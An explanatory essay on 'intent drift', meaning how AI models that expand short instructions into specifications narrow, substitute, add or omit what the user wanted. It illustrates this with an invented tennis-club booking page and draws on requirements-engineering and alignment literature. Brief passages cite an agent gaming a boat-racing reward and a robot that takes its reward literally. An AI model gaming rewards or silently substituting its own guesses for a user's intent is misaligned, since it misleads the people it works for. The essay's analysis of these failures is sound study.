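# Intent drift when AI models turn brief instructions into detailed specifications

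## From a short instruction to a detailed specification

Intent drift is the gap between what a person wants and the detailed specification an AI model writes from their short instruction. The person might type one or two sentences asking for a piece of software or a research summary. The model turns those sentences into a plan or a list of requirements, and a program, often the same model, then works from the longer text. To write the specification, the model has to settle questions the person never raised, and only some of its answers match what the person wanted.

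The problem is older than AI, and requirements engineering, the study of how people's wishes become specifications, developed in response to it. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (Breaux and Singhal, 2026) cites Winston Royce's 1970 complaint that software teams found the gaps in their requirements only during testing, when they first experienced the requirements rather than analysed them. For most of the time since, human developers read specifications and could ask when they noticed something odd. Now coding agents (language models that write and run software over many steps) take specifications as direct input.

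### The chain from intent to result

A person's *intent* is what they want, including conditions they did not state. The *instruction* is the short text they give. In a step called *elaboration*, a model expands the instruction into a *specification*, a detailed statement of what somebody must do or build, in prose, tests or formal notation. Intent drift arises during this step. The *result* is the final output.

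Elaboration can go wrong because a short instruction usually fits several outcomes, and the person wants only some of them. This is called *underspecification*. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or remove every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. A typical model writes the first program, which is wrong if the person wanted the second. A human developer would draw on knowledge of the project, or ask. The model, according to Lahiri, falls back on statistical patterns in its training data.

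One remedy is to write more down before any code exists. In *Spec-Driven Development*, Piskala (2026) starts from the prompt "Add photo sharing to my app", which leaves open the file formats, the size limits and who may delete what. The paper's more detailed specification settles these questions, for example by accepting JPEG or PNG files up to 10 MB and allowing only the uploader to delete a photo. This works well if the person who wants photo sharing supplies the answers. If a model supplies them, they are still guesses, but other agents will treat them as settled because they are in the specification. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about specifications in formal logic in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, where they write that handing the job to a fallible model "only relocates the trust problem".

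### Where models do the elaboration

Software development offers the clearest cases. *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026), by an engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a system of three agents. A planner expanded a prompt of one to four sentences into a full product specification, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator tested the running application. One prompt was a single-sentence request for a retro video game maker with a level editor, a sprite editor, behaviours for characters and objects, and a playable test mode. The planner returned 16 features spread over ten rounds of work. They included sound effects and music, an AI-assisted level designer, and a way to export games as shareable links.

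Those extras are weak evidence of drift. Nobody had asked for them by name, but the engineer had told the planner to be ambitious about scope and to look for places to add AI features, and preferred the result. A single agent working from the same sentence produced a game that did not respond to the controls, while the three-agent version was playable. In later runs without the planner, the generator built applications with fewer features. Elaboration is useful, which is why developers keep it. The engineer still kept fine technical detail out of the planner's specification, concerned that a mistake there would carry through to everything built from it.

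An undated course page from Anthropic recommends a similar division of labour to companies. A product owner, the person responsible for what a product should do, approves a short statement of intent. Claude writes the requirements and design from it, and the product owner then reviews this text, none of which they wrote. In the page's example, an insurer wants customers to see the status of their claims online. The statement of intent doesn't specify whether outside loss adjusters need access too. Claude leaves them out of the specification because they have no account on the site, and lists that choice as a concern for the security team, so a reviewer can see it even if it is wrong. Tools such as GitHub Spec Kit and Amazon Kiro bring the same practice of writing a specification before code into everyday programming.

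Elaboration also happens outside software development. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans research from a user's query and creates other agents to search in parallel. Each agent works from a brief. According to a passage Simon Willison quotes from the post, the brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. A one-line query will not contain all of that, so the lead agent has to make up the rest.

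### The tennis court

An invented case, small enough to hold in the head, helps to tell the kinds of drift apart. The secretary of a tennis club gives a model this instruction:

> Make a web page where our members can book the tennis court.

The secretary knows much more than the sentence contains. The club has one court. A singles match takes an hour, and a doubles match takes two. A member who finds a free time should have it immediately, without waiting for anyone's permission. The annual subscription covers the court, so nobody pays to book. And on Tuesdays a local school has the court. The model writes a specification of four lines:

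- L1. Members log in.
- L2. A booking lasts exactly one hour.
- L3. Members send requests, which an administrator approves.
- L4. Members pay by card.

L1 is a correct inference. The instruction doesn't mention logging in, but "our members" implies that the page can distinguish members from strangers, and the secretary would agree at once. A model that added nothing to the instruction would be no help, so a new line is not in itself much evidence of drift.

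L2 is a *narrowing*, meaning the specification permits only part of what the person wanted. One-hour bookings are fine for singles, but people who want to play doubles cannot reserve enough time to finish.

L3 is a *substitution*, in which the specification replaces the intended behaviour with a different one. The club wanted immediate booking, and the administrator's approval replaces that rather than simply adding a step.

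L4 is an *addition*, a requirement that corresponds to nothing in the intent. It looks reasonable because plenty of booking sites take payment, so a reader in a hurry might accept it.

The last kind is *omission*, where the specification lacks a condition that belongs to the intent. Here, the specification doesn't mention Tuesdays. Neither did the instruction, so it is debatable whether elaboration introduced the gap. But the instruction left the choice of days open, and a specification that other agents build from settles it, because a booking page with no rule about Tuesdays will offer Tuesdays.

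### Soundness and completeness

We can describe these failures more exactly with sets. A behaviour here is the full record of one booking: who made it, for what day and how long, whether the page confirmed it immediately, and what the member paid. P is the set of behaviours that the specification permits, and W is the set that the person wants.

- The specification is *sound* if every behaviour it allows is intended: P ⊆ W.
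- It is *complete* if it allows every intended behaviour: W ⊆ P.

If both hold, the two sets are the same and the specification is correct. The definition comes from Dai and colleagues, who use it in a method that compares a model's specifications across two formal languages. Their example is a function that returns the position of the last number in a list that is smaller than the number before it, or −1 if there is none. One specification from a model accepted the right answer for every list, so it was complete. It also accepted −1 for lists where such a number exists, so it was unsound. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the right answer is position 1, counting from zero, but a faulty program that returned −1 passed the check. A specification that always required a position would be sound but incomplete, because it would reject −1 for lists where −1 is right.

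The tennis specification as a whole fails both conditions about as badly as it could. Every booking it permits involves an approval and a card payment, the club wanted neither, and so P and W have no member in common. To see what each line contributes, put it by itself into an otherwise correct specification:

| Change to a correct specification | Kind of drift | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
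| L1: members log in | none | yes | yes |
| L2: exactly one hour | narrowing | yes | no, it rules out two-hour bookings |
| L3: an administrator approves requests | substitution | no, it allows bookings that wait for approval | no, it rules out immediate bookings |
| L4: members pay by card | addition | no, it allows bookings that cost money | no, it rules out free bookings |
| No rule about Tuesdays | omission | no, it allows bookings in the school's time | yes |

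The kinds of drift do not correspond one to one with the two conditions. L4 breaks both conditions because payment is compulsory. An optional extra, such as a button to buy tennis balls when booking a court, would break only soundness, since members could still book as the club intended.

The specification in the Tuesday row is missing a rule, which in ordinary speech would make it incomplete. Here it counts as complete but unsound, because a missing restriction lets in too much. Lahiri uses the two terms the other way round, calling a specification sound if it rejects no correct program and complete if it rejects the incorrect ones. By those definitions, the missing Tuesday rule makes the specification incomplete.

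Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition has a practical limit. A computer can compare two formal specifications, but it cannot compare a specification with W, because only the user knows what W contains.

### Verification and validation

Requirements engineers therefore distinguish *verification*, which checks that the result meets the specification, from *validation*, which checks that the specification meets the intent. San José State University's *Requirements Validation* gives the traditional questions as "Are we building the thing right?" for verification and "Are we building the right thing?" for validation.

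Suppose one agent builds the tennis page from L1 to L4 and a second agent tests it. The second agent tries to reserve two hours, then tries to book without a card. The page refuses both requests, so both tests pass. If the first agent had thought of doubles matches and allowed two hours, the second agent would have reported a bug. Thorough testing of this sort makes a drifted line harder to correct.

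Anthropic's three-agent system provides an example where this mechanism helped. The planner expanded a one-line request for a browser-based music production program into a full specification, and the generator built the application. The evaluator then reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline and had no visual editors for effects, adding that "the spec explicitly calls for them". A musician would probably have wanted both features, but an evaluator that grades against the specification would enforce L4 just as strictly.

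Validation has no such reference text. Lahiri calls it the central bottleneck, since the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. The vocabulary also varies. Piskala names the last phase of specification-first work "Validate" but describes it as checking whether the code meets the spec, which is verification. The phase can include acceptance testing by the people who wanted the software, and Piskala allows for revising a specification that turns out to be wrong. Still, a team could report that it had validated its code in this sense without anyone asking the club about doubles.

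### What must be true of the world

L2, L3 and L4 misstate what the club wants from its booking page. The Tuesday problem has a different root, a fact about the court, and the standard tool for handling such facts comes from the computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. Their 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" sorts the statements in a requirements document into three types, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* summarises for students. A requirement expresses what the customer would like to be true of the world because of the machine. A domain assumption states what is true of the world whatever the machine does. A specification describes desired behaviour that a programmer can implement directly. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) gives the relation between them:

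K, S ⊢ R

K stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirements. The symbol ⊢ means that the statements on the left together imply the statement on the right. K and S must also be consistent with each other, as *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (2015) states. Otherwise every contradictory specification would qualify, since anything follows from a contradiction.

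The specification alone seldom implies the requirement, because the requirement concerns the world and the machine interacts with only a small part of it. Zave, in her account of the paper, writes that for requirements the environment "is the only thing". *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) describes train software that holds the door-control output at "closed" whenever the measured speed is above zero. This keeps the doors of a moving train shut only if the speed sensor reads correctly and the door mechanism responds to the output.

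Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, work through the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. One requirement is that nobody enters without paying, or more exactly that the number of entries never exceeds the number of coins. The computer cannot detect entries, but it can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. A specification for the lock can guarantee the requirement only because pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, and because nobody can push a locked barrier. The zoo also did not want payments and entries to alternate strictly, since a teacher may pay for a whole class before the first child goes through. A designer who assumed that one visitor must enter after each coin before the next coin is accepted would have narrowed the requirement in much the same way as L2.

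Now apply the formula to the tennis court. Suppose the secretary has already corrected L2, L3 and L4.

- R: A member with a confirmed booking has the court for that time.
- S: The page confirms a booking only if no other booking overlaps with it.
- K: Nobody uses the court except members with confirmed bookings.

K and S together imply R, because under S no other member holds the same time, and under K nobody else will be there. But K is false, so even if an agent builds S without a bug, a member can book four o'clock on a Tuesday, receive a confirmation, and find a school class on the court.

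The argument for R fails once we replace the false statement with the true one, that the school uses the court on Tuesdays and only members with bookings use it at other times. S therefore needs another rule saying that the page must not confirm bookings for Tuesdays. The unwanted L3 might have hidden this problem, because an administrator who knew about the school would have rejected Tuesday requests.

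*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) divides verification and validation into two checks each. Verification checks whether the program satisfies the specification, and whether the specification satisfies the stated requirements given the stated domain properties. The Tuesday page passes both. Validation checks whether the developers found all the relevant requirements, which is where L2 to L4 failed, and whether they found all the relevant domain properties, which is where the Tuesday page fails. Easterbrook gives the example of a door that opens with a password. The same program and specification may work well in an office but fail in a care home, where residents who cannot remember their passwords share them.

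The model in the tennis case wrote down no K, so the secretary has four lines to read and no statement about Tuesdays to correct. A fifth line reading "Assumption: only members use the court" would have been useful because it was false and the secretary could have corrected it. In *Validating Requirements*, Glinz (2022) lists the reasonableness of assumptions about the context among the things to validate. A better model would not necessarily have filled the gap unaided. Breaux and Singhal point out that people hold knowledge they do not voice, often because they do not realise they have it, and that what nobody writes down is unlikely to reach a model's training data. The school's arrangement with this club is an example of such knowledge.

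## Which intent a specification should follow

The tennis specification counts as drifted only because there is a list of the secretary's wishes to compare it with. Real users rarely supply such a list, so anyone measuring drift has to choose a standard. There are at least four candidates: the literal words of the instruction, what the person meant by them at the time, what the person would endorse on reflection, and what the person accepts after seeing the result.

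The choice matters because the candidates can conflict. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six things an AI system could follow: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences (the ones a person's behaviour shows), informed preferences, interests and values. The four candidates here closely resemble the first four. Interests (what is objectively good for a person) and values (what is morally right) work better as limits on a specification than as accounts of the intent it should follow. For example, a booking page that secretly sold members' addresses would be wrong even if the secretary had wanted it.

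### Four standards

One standard is the literal words of the instruction, which anyone can check a specification against without knowing what the secretary had in mind. The usual objection is that getting exactly what you asked for can defeat your purpose, as it did when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Gabriel adds the case of an agent trained to score points in a boat-racing game, which circled to collect them and never finished the race. The words of a short instruction also permit too many different specifications. For example, a page that takes bookings for exactly one hour and charges a card is still a page where members can book the court. This standard catches a specification that contradicts the instruction, but misses most of what goes wrong when a model adds detail.

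A specification could follow what the person meant. Gabriel thinks researchers are right to try to close the gap between instruction and intention, but warns that this may require understanding the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. Intentions can also be misinformed, irrational or harmful, and sometimes a person has no well-formed intention about the situation that arises. In the tennis case, the secretary was probably not thinking about the school while typing. If "meant" covers only what the secretary had in mind at that moment, then opening the court on Tuesdays is not drift, which can't be right. The standard has to include background conditions that the person would confirm at once.

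**What the person would endorse on reflection.** Suppose immediate booking lets one member reserve every Saturday morning until October. The secretary never meant to limit bookings, but might well want a limit after thinking about it for five minutes. Gabriel's case for informed preferences is that they screen out errors due to missing information and poor reasoning. But nobody can observe these preferences, so in elaboration the model has to infer them by correcting the ones the person actually shows. The model could get this wrong, since a club with a dozen members might be happy without a limit.

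A specification could follow **what the person accepts after seeing the result**, which can at least be observed. But many wishes can explain the same behaviour, a problem Gabriel takes from work on inferring goals from actions. A secretary who accepts a draft that includes card payments may want them, may not care, or may have missed that line. People also adapt their preferences to what they have. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, because they may be "underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive". Approval of a draft is a useful measurement of what the person wanted, but a poor definition of it.

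By default, most specifications should follow what the person meant, including those background conditions. If the person might think differently on reflection, the model has a reason to raise the point with them, but that doesn't entitle it to write the version they might come to prefer.

### The instruction as evidence

What the person meant is still hidden, so a model has to infer it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives the form of the inference:

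P(intent | instruction) ∝ P(instruction | intent) × P(intent)

The left side is the probability that a person wants a certain thing, given what they wrote. The first factor on the right is the probability that someone who wants that thing would write those words. The second, called the *prior*, is the probability that the person wants it before anyone reads the instruction. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the probabilities.

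Suppose the secretary later writes "Clear out last season's bookings", which could mean deleting the records, or taking them off the calendar and keeping them. Suppose also that both wishes are equally common among club secretaries, and that 40% of those who want deletion would use these words, against 10% of those who want to keep the records. Multiplying each prior by the matching percentage gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for deletion and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for keeping, so the probability of deletion is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8. If this club reports its court use at the annual meeting, and that fact lowers the prior for deletion to 0.2, both products become 0.08 and the two readings of the same sentence are equally likely.

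Language models do not compute this sum explicitly, but the formula is a good guide to where their readings come from. Much of a model's prior comes from its training text. If most booking systems in that text take cards, a line like L4 will look normal. Developers then shift the prior with further training, often on people's choices between answers, and with their own documents about how the model should behave. All of this concerns people in general, so anything specific to one club has to come from the context, such as earlier messages, files or stored memories.

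Even with a correct probability, what to write depends on how much work each mistake would cause. Suppose that if the club loses records it wanted to keep, someone must spend ten hours rebuilding them from old emails, but if records the secretary wanted deleted are kept, tidying up later takes one hour.

| Specification | Probability that it is wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
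| Delete the records | 0.2 | 10 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Keep them off the calendar | 0.8 | 1 hour | 0.8 hours |

Deletion is four times as likely to be what the secretary meant, but it is the worse choice unless its probability exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91. The better specification will probably depart from the secretary's intent, so counting departures alone would rank the two wrongly. A quick question might be better than either, depending on how much trouble it is to ask.

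### Inverse Reward Design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) formalises this idea for robots. The robots follow a *reward function*, a formula that scores behaviour, and its designer may leave something out. In the paper's example, Alice wants her robot Rob to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass, but she never thinks of lava. When Rob later meets some, he may drive straight into it if he takes her formula as a complete account of what she wants.

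The proposal is to treat the written reward as an observation about the intended one. It starts from the assumption that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the setting they have in mind. Let V be the value, by Alice's true reward, of the behaviour that her written reward produces in that setting. Then:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

The number β expresses how good Alice is at writing rewards. If β is zero, she might write anything, and as β grows she almost always writes the one that works best. Bayes' rule turns this round:

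P(true reward | written reward) ∝ (exp(β × V) / Z) × P(true reward)

Z is the total of exp(β × V) over all the rewards Alice could have written. Without it, a candidate could look probable just because it gives high scores to all behaviour.

Two candidates for the true reward might differ only on lava, with one penalising it heavily and the other ignoring it. Alice's setting contains no lava, so V and Z are the same for both. Her written reward therefore leaves their relative probability unchanged from the prior, and Rob should not infer from her silence about lava that she doesn't mind it.

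Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand ordinary speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. The listener's inference depends on what else the speaker could have said, and Rob's depends on what Alice was picturing when she wrote.

The robot acted on this uncertainty by drawing a sample of plausible true rewards and planning for the worst of them. The experiments used a simulated grid world, with training maps of 70% dirt and 30% grass and test maps that were 5% lava. The robot avoided the lava reliably when it had a separate signal for each terrain. In a harder version, it received only 50 raw measurements per square, with no signal for lava, but still did better than a robot that took the reward literally. Every method did worse when Alice's reward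 relied on a classifier that had to label each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot failed because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as target. Inferring the true reward was difficult because the method had to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels using a simple weighted sum of the raw measurements, while also estimating how uncertain that explanation was.

The designers were simulated, so the results show that the inference works when designers make the kind of mistake the model assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left tests with people and with more systematic errors to later work. They also point out that a robot that plans for the worst will avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava, and that the method can't find a true reward that its prior leaves out. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) still uses the same basic setup,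 in which the agent optimises a written proxy for a true reward it does not know.

Tuesdays play the same role in the tennis club example as lava does in Rob's. If the secretary was picturing an ordinary weekend when writing the instruction, the lack of any mention of Tuesdays is very little evidence of what should happen on them. The analogy is imperfect because Rob knows which setting Alice had in mind, while a model given a one-line instruction also has to guess the setting. A specification that planned for the worst might also refuse bookings on every day the secretary had not confirmed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that using their method well would depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions.

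### Why writing more is not enough

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that no instruction can cover every case, so a longer one from the secretary would still have left gaps. Economists call a contract *complete* if it settles what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts are incomplete because people cannot foresee every circumstance, thinking and drafting take effort, and some conditions are impossible to describe clearly or to verify afterwards. Even "deliver 100 pound of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. Some gaps are deliberate because the parties expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate.

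People manage anyway, because a contract contains more than its written terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take the case of someone paid for each box they carry across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks round it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. They know that other people would blame them for breaking it and that they might have to pay for it or lose the job. Culture, reputation and, if necessary, a court supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. A fixed rule against breaking things wouldn't be enough either, since breaking the vase might be justified if the boxes held equipment that a trauma patient needed immediately.

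The impossibility of completeness carries over to a language model writing a specification. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument directly to language models, on the grounds that nobody can define the right reward for every possible input and output. But the argument shows only that some gaps must remain, and it doesn't justify any particular gap. For example, a single sentence about doubles matches would have prevented L2.

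The part about shared norms applies better to AI models now than it did in 2018, when Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were calling for tools that would let a robot read the norms around it. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing has been exposed to many examples of such norms, so it can infer that a members' page needs a login, much as the worker knows to walk round the vase. It still can't infer a local arrangement like the school's. A new human employee couldn't either, but might hear about it informally from colleagues.

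Enforcement is the part of contracting that applies least well to AI. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that fines, dismissal and a bad reputation seem hard to apply to it. A user and a model also don't bargain over terms, each with something to hide, as the parties to a contract may. Their interests are supposed to coincide, so renegotiation should be easy. The secretary can correct the specification, but only after noticing what needs correcting.

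Their survey also warns against filling every gap with more requirements. Economic research on agents with several tasks found that strong rewards for what is easy to measure can draw effort away from what isn't, as when teachers paid by test scores teach to the test. Similarly, a specification with twenty precise lines about page speed and button colours might lead a coding agent to put less effort into making the page easy for members to use, which nobody wrote down because it is hard to test.

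### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Contract law supplies default terms when the parties have said nothing. The closest equivalent for a language model is its developer's published account of how it should behave.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. It calls the first, faithfulness to human intent, "the foundation of this approach" (quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment where instructions give no guidance. A new subsection of the Spec covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what someone wants.

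The new text takes a position on most of the four standards. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces passages in which OpenAI rejects a model that follows instructions only literally, and also one that "optimizes for immediate approval". OpenAI is just as wary of a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because that replaces the person's judgment with the model's. The model can still raise what a user might think on reflection, for example by saying they might regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its forecast as a decision the user has made. By this test, a model could suggest to the secretary a limit on Saturday bookings, but should not quietly write one into the specification.

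Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, welcomes the discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with hard cases. He also regrets that OpenAI moved its principle on controlling side effects from the document's top level to a level that users can explicitly override.

In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Giving a single word to someone who asks for a word that means happy would be too literal, because they may want several to choose from. Rewriting the content of an essay when someone asks for help with its flow would be too liberal, because they probably don't want that. Claude should also attend to the person's final goals and to "background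 desiderata", which are implicit standards the person might not mention even if asked to describe their goals. A programmer's wish to stay in the same programming language is one example, and the secretary's Tuesdays are arguably another.

Under this guidance, a person who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them. For the tennis page, a model following the same guidance would suggest card payment alongside the specification instead of adding it as line L4.

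Askell and Carlsmith also tell Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but not to check in needlessly on simple tasks. The most plausible interpretation of "Clear out last season's bookings" was deletion, the more harmful choice. The document also warns against severe or irreversible harm even when a user asks for it, which would cover some of these cases. Losing a few booking records would hardly be severe, so here Claude has to use its own judgment to weigh the consequences.

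Both companies describe how they want models to behave. OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. Experiments are needed to determine how closely models follow a person's intent in practice.

### Wishes that do not exist yet

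All of this assumes that there is an intent to find. The writer Venkatesh Rao doubts this in *Intentions have a surprising amount of detail*, which describes using Claude to move a large blog to a new site. The move took hundreds of decisions over 16 sessions. Rao had opinions at every level of the project, but many of them formed only when the work required a choice. In Rao's view, the goal is not fully defined until the project is finished, and getting a complex project right from a single prompt is a myth. Gabriel mentions a related philosophical idea, Michael Bratman's account of intentions as parts of plans that people leave partial and fill in later.

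If Rao is right, some of what looks like drift isn't drift, because the user had no earlier wish for the specification to depart from. But the evidence is one person's experience with a personal website, where nearly every choice involves taste. Other tasks depend less on it. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, consider a request to create a file at a given location, with no mention of its contents, its owner or who may open it. The user probably already knows some of these details, and others depend on the machine, such as which users exist to own the file. Councilman and colleagues define intent as the set of all programs the user would find acceptable, which also allows for details the user doesn't care about. For example, the user may not mind if a program unnecessarily installs a tool the machine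 already has.

The tennis secretary has wishes of both sorts. Doubles matches, free booking and the school's Tuesdays were settled before the instruction existed, and a specification that gets them wrong has drifted, even if the secretary later accepts it. But the secretary may never have thought about how many weeks ahead members can book. If the model writes "four weeks", the secretary may come to see that as the natural rule, just as they might have with "two weeks".

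Even when a user has no preference about a detail, their values limit what the model should write. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) distinguishes preferences, which depend on how we currently understand our options, from values, which are what we really care about. The secretary may have no preference between letting members book two weeks ahead and four, but care a good deal that a few keen members don't take all the good times. That concern rules out some answers, such as letting members book a whole year ahead with no limit. The secretary can answer a question about Tuesdays from memory, but how far ahead members can book is a decision, and the secretary may need to see a few options before making it.

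## What short instructions leave out, and which gaps do damage

An instruction may fit several outcomes because its wording has more than one reading (*ambiguity*) or because it doesn't mention some condition (*omission*). The tennis secretary's problem was almost all omission. "Make a web page where our members can book the tennis court" is clear English, and rewording it more clearly would not have told the model about doubles matches or the school. Requirements engineers have nevertheless put a lot of work into finding and removing ambiguity, and they disagree about how much harm it does.

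### Four kinds of ambiguity

*The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents* (Ribeiro, 2016) draws on linguistics to describe about ten types of ambiguity. Most concern the meaning of a word, the structure of a sentence, a reference to something earlier, or vagueness.

Suppose the secretary adds "let seniors book first". Tennis clubs use "senior" both for older players and for all adults, so the model must pick a meaning. "Email members about bookings on Tuesdays" is ambiguous in structure, because "on Tuesdays" could describe when the emails go out or which bookings they are about.

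Ribeiro illustrates ambiguous reference with three consecutive rules for a library system. If a user requests an available book, the system assigns it to them. If the book is out on loan, the system places a hold. The last rule begins "If so" and adds one to the book's count of requests. "So" might refer to the hold alone or to both cases, and the two readings would produce different counts. *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements* (Yang, de Roeck and colleagues, 2011) describes an automated way to find references of this kind that readers are likely to interpret differently.

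Vagueness leaves a boundary undefined. *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements* (de Bruijn and Dekkers, 2010) quotes a requirement that batch programs finish "within a reasonable time frame". The contractor made the programs faster but still did not know what running time would be acceptable.

Some ambiguities are visible only to people who know the field. A University of Waterloo research page summarises a doctoral thesis by Kamsties, which discusses a sentence about a system that injects coolant when the pressure falls below a threshold. The sentence is grammatical but doesn't specify whether the system injects once or keeps injecting.

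Readers often miss an ambiguity because they assume the first reading that occurs to them is the only one. The writer can be equally unaware of it, which Berry (2007), in *Ambiguity in NL Requirements Documents*, calls "subconscious ambiguation". If both miss the ambiguity, neither has a reason to ask about it.

Formal notation doesn't solve this. According to the University of Waterloo summary, an ambiguity translated into a formal language becomes an "unambiguously wrong" statement, which the customer still has to notice. A model can have the same effect when it expands an instruction. If it turns "let seniors book first" into "members aged 60 and over may book two days before other members", the new line is precise but doesn't show that the model chose the age and the two-day period.

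### Conditions nobody writes down

Omissions are harder to find because the instruction contains no phrase to examine. One way to sort them is by why the person left a condition out.

Sometimes people leave details out just to save effort. Typing is slow, so they cut what seems minor and hope that the agent will infer it. *Being a Long Prompter*, a 2026 blog post from the University of Washington research group UW PLSE, points out that if programs get longer while prompts stay the same length, the agent must be making more of the decisions. The post separates details people don't care about from details they care about but were too lazy to type or had not realised they cared about. It recommends dictating prompts instead of typing them, and including the background to a request, since an agent that knows the reason for a task has a better chance of guessing the rest.

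Some wishes form only once there is something to react to, as Rao found when moving a blog, so a later correction doesn't prove that the person had the wish at the start. The post is therefore too strict when it also holds that anyone who later adds requirements is admitting that the first prompt was incomplete.

People also leave out what they think the other party already knows. For *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), Petridis, Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked 16 professionals to specify a long project twice, once for a colleague and once for an AI system. For the colleague, the professionals gave the general aim and omitted whatever an expert would know or could find out. They treated much of this common ground as settled when the person was hired. For the AI, they added background documents, step-by-step instructions and rules about when to check in. One participant's version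 for the AI repeated everything in the version for a colleague, then added more, including an instruction never to make assumptions.

These participants were early adopters who had learned not to rely on a model's judgment. They never ran their specifications, so the study doesn't show whether the extra detail helped. Less experienced people might well write to a model as they would to a colleague and leave out just as much.

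A person may also lack the technical term. The tennis secretary knows that two members can't have the court at once, but has probably never heard of a *race condition*, in which two requests arrive so close together that the program accepts both. A programmer would name it in the specification. The secretary would have to describe it, and it may never have come up while the club kept its bookings in a paper diary.

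The hardest omissions to fix involve *tacit knowledge*, which people use without putting it into words. The secretary's knowledge of the school's Tuesdays may be of this kind. Dictation or a longer text box might not bring it out, which is one reason requirements engineers interview people and watch them work.

### Does ambiguity make projects fail?

Yang and colleagues call ambiguity *nocuous*, or harmful, when different readers interpret the same text differently. If everyone reads an ambiguous sentence the same way, the ambiguity is innocuous. De Bruijn and Dekkers credit this distinction to Chantree and colleagues (2006). Harm therefore depends on the readers as well as the text. "Seniors" may be clear within a club that has only ever used it for adults, but still mislead a web developer. The danger is greatest when the developer doesn't notice the ambiguity, because the mistake then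 stays hidden until somebody uses the page.

Field studies have found less damage than this argument suggests. De Bruijn and Dekkers examined a data-processing system that took about 21 person-years of work and was cancelled in 2009, after independent testers found more than 100 blocking faults. The contractor blamed many of the faults on ambiguity in the requirements. Three experienced outsiders read a sample of 102 requirements and came up with at least two interpretations for 66 of them.

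The researchers then traced the causes of 40 serious issues, including five they had picked because ambiguity seemed a likely cause. They attributed only one issue, the slow batch programs, to ambiguity. Fixing it took about 550 hours, roughly 2% of the budget overrun.

Omission did more damage in the same project. De Bruijn and Dekkers found no written requirement behind five of the 40 issues, and classed one more as a request for a new feature. They attributed 27 to faulty implementation, but when they re-examined 13 of those, nine had no written requirement either. In total, at least 15 of the 40 issues lacked one. De Bruijn and Dekkers would reclassify the nine as requests for new features, but the contractor had accepted them as bugs because the complaints seemed reasonable, which suggests that the requirements had been omitted.

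Other results are consistent with this. Ribeiro summarises Philippo's study of a successful project, in which three of 100 defects came from ambiguous requirements and looked cheap to repair. Across 40 industrial projects, the level of ambiguity in the requirements did not correlate with project success.

Ribeiro objected that de Bruijn and Philippo had both sampled defects at random, which could easily miss a rare but expensive one. Ribeiro therefore searched all of the more than 12,000 requirements for three systems at one company, looking for ambiguities that people tend not to notice, such as a badly placed "only", and found 18 in 277 pages. The chief requirements engineers had time to review four that Ribeiro had ranked as most likely to cause damage. They had not noticed any of these ambiguities, but reported that everyone on their teams had read each one as intended. These results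 supported the earlier studies.

I would not conclude from this that ambiguity is harmless when a model is the reader.

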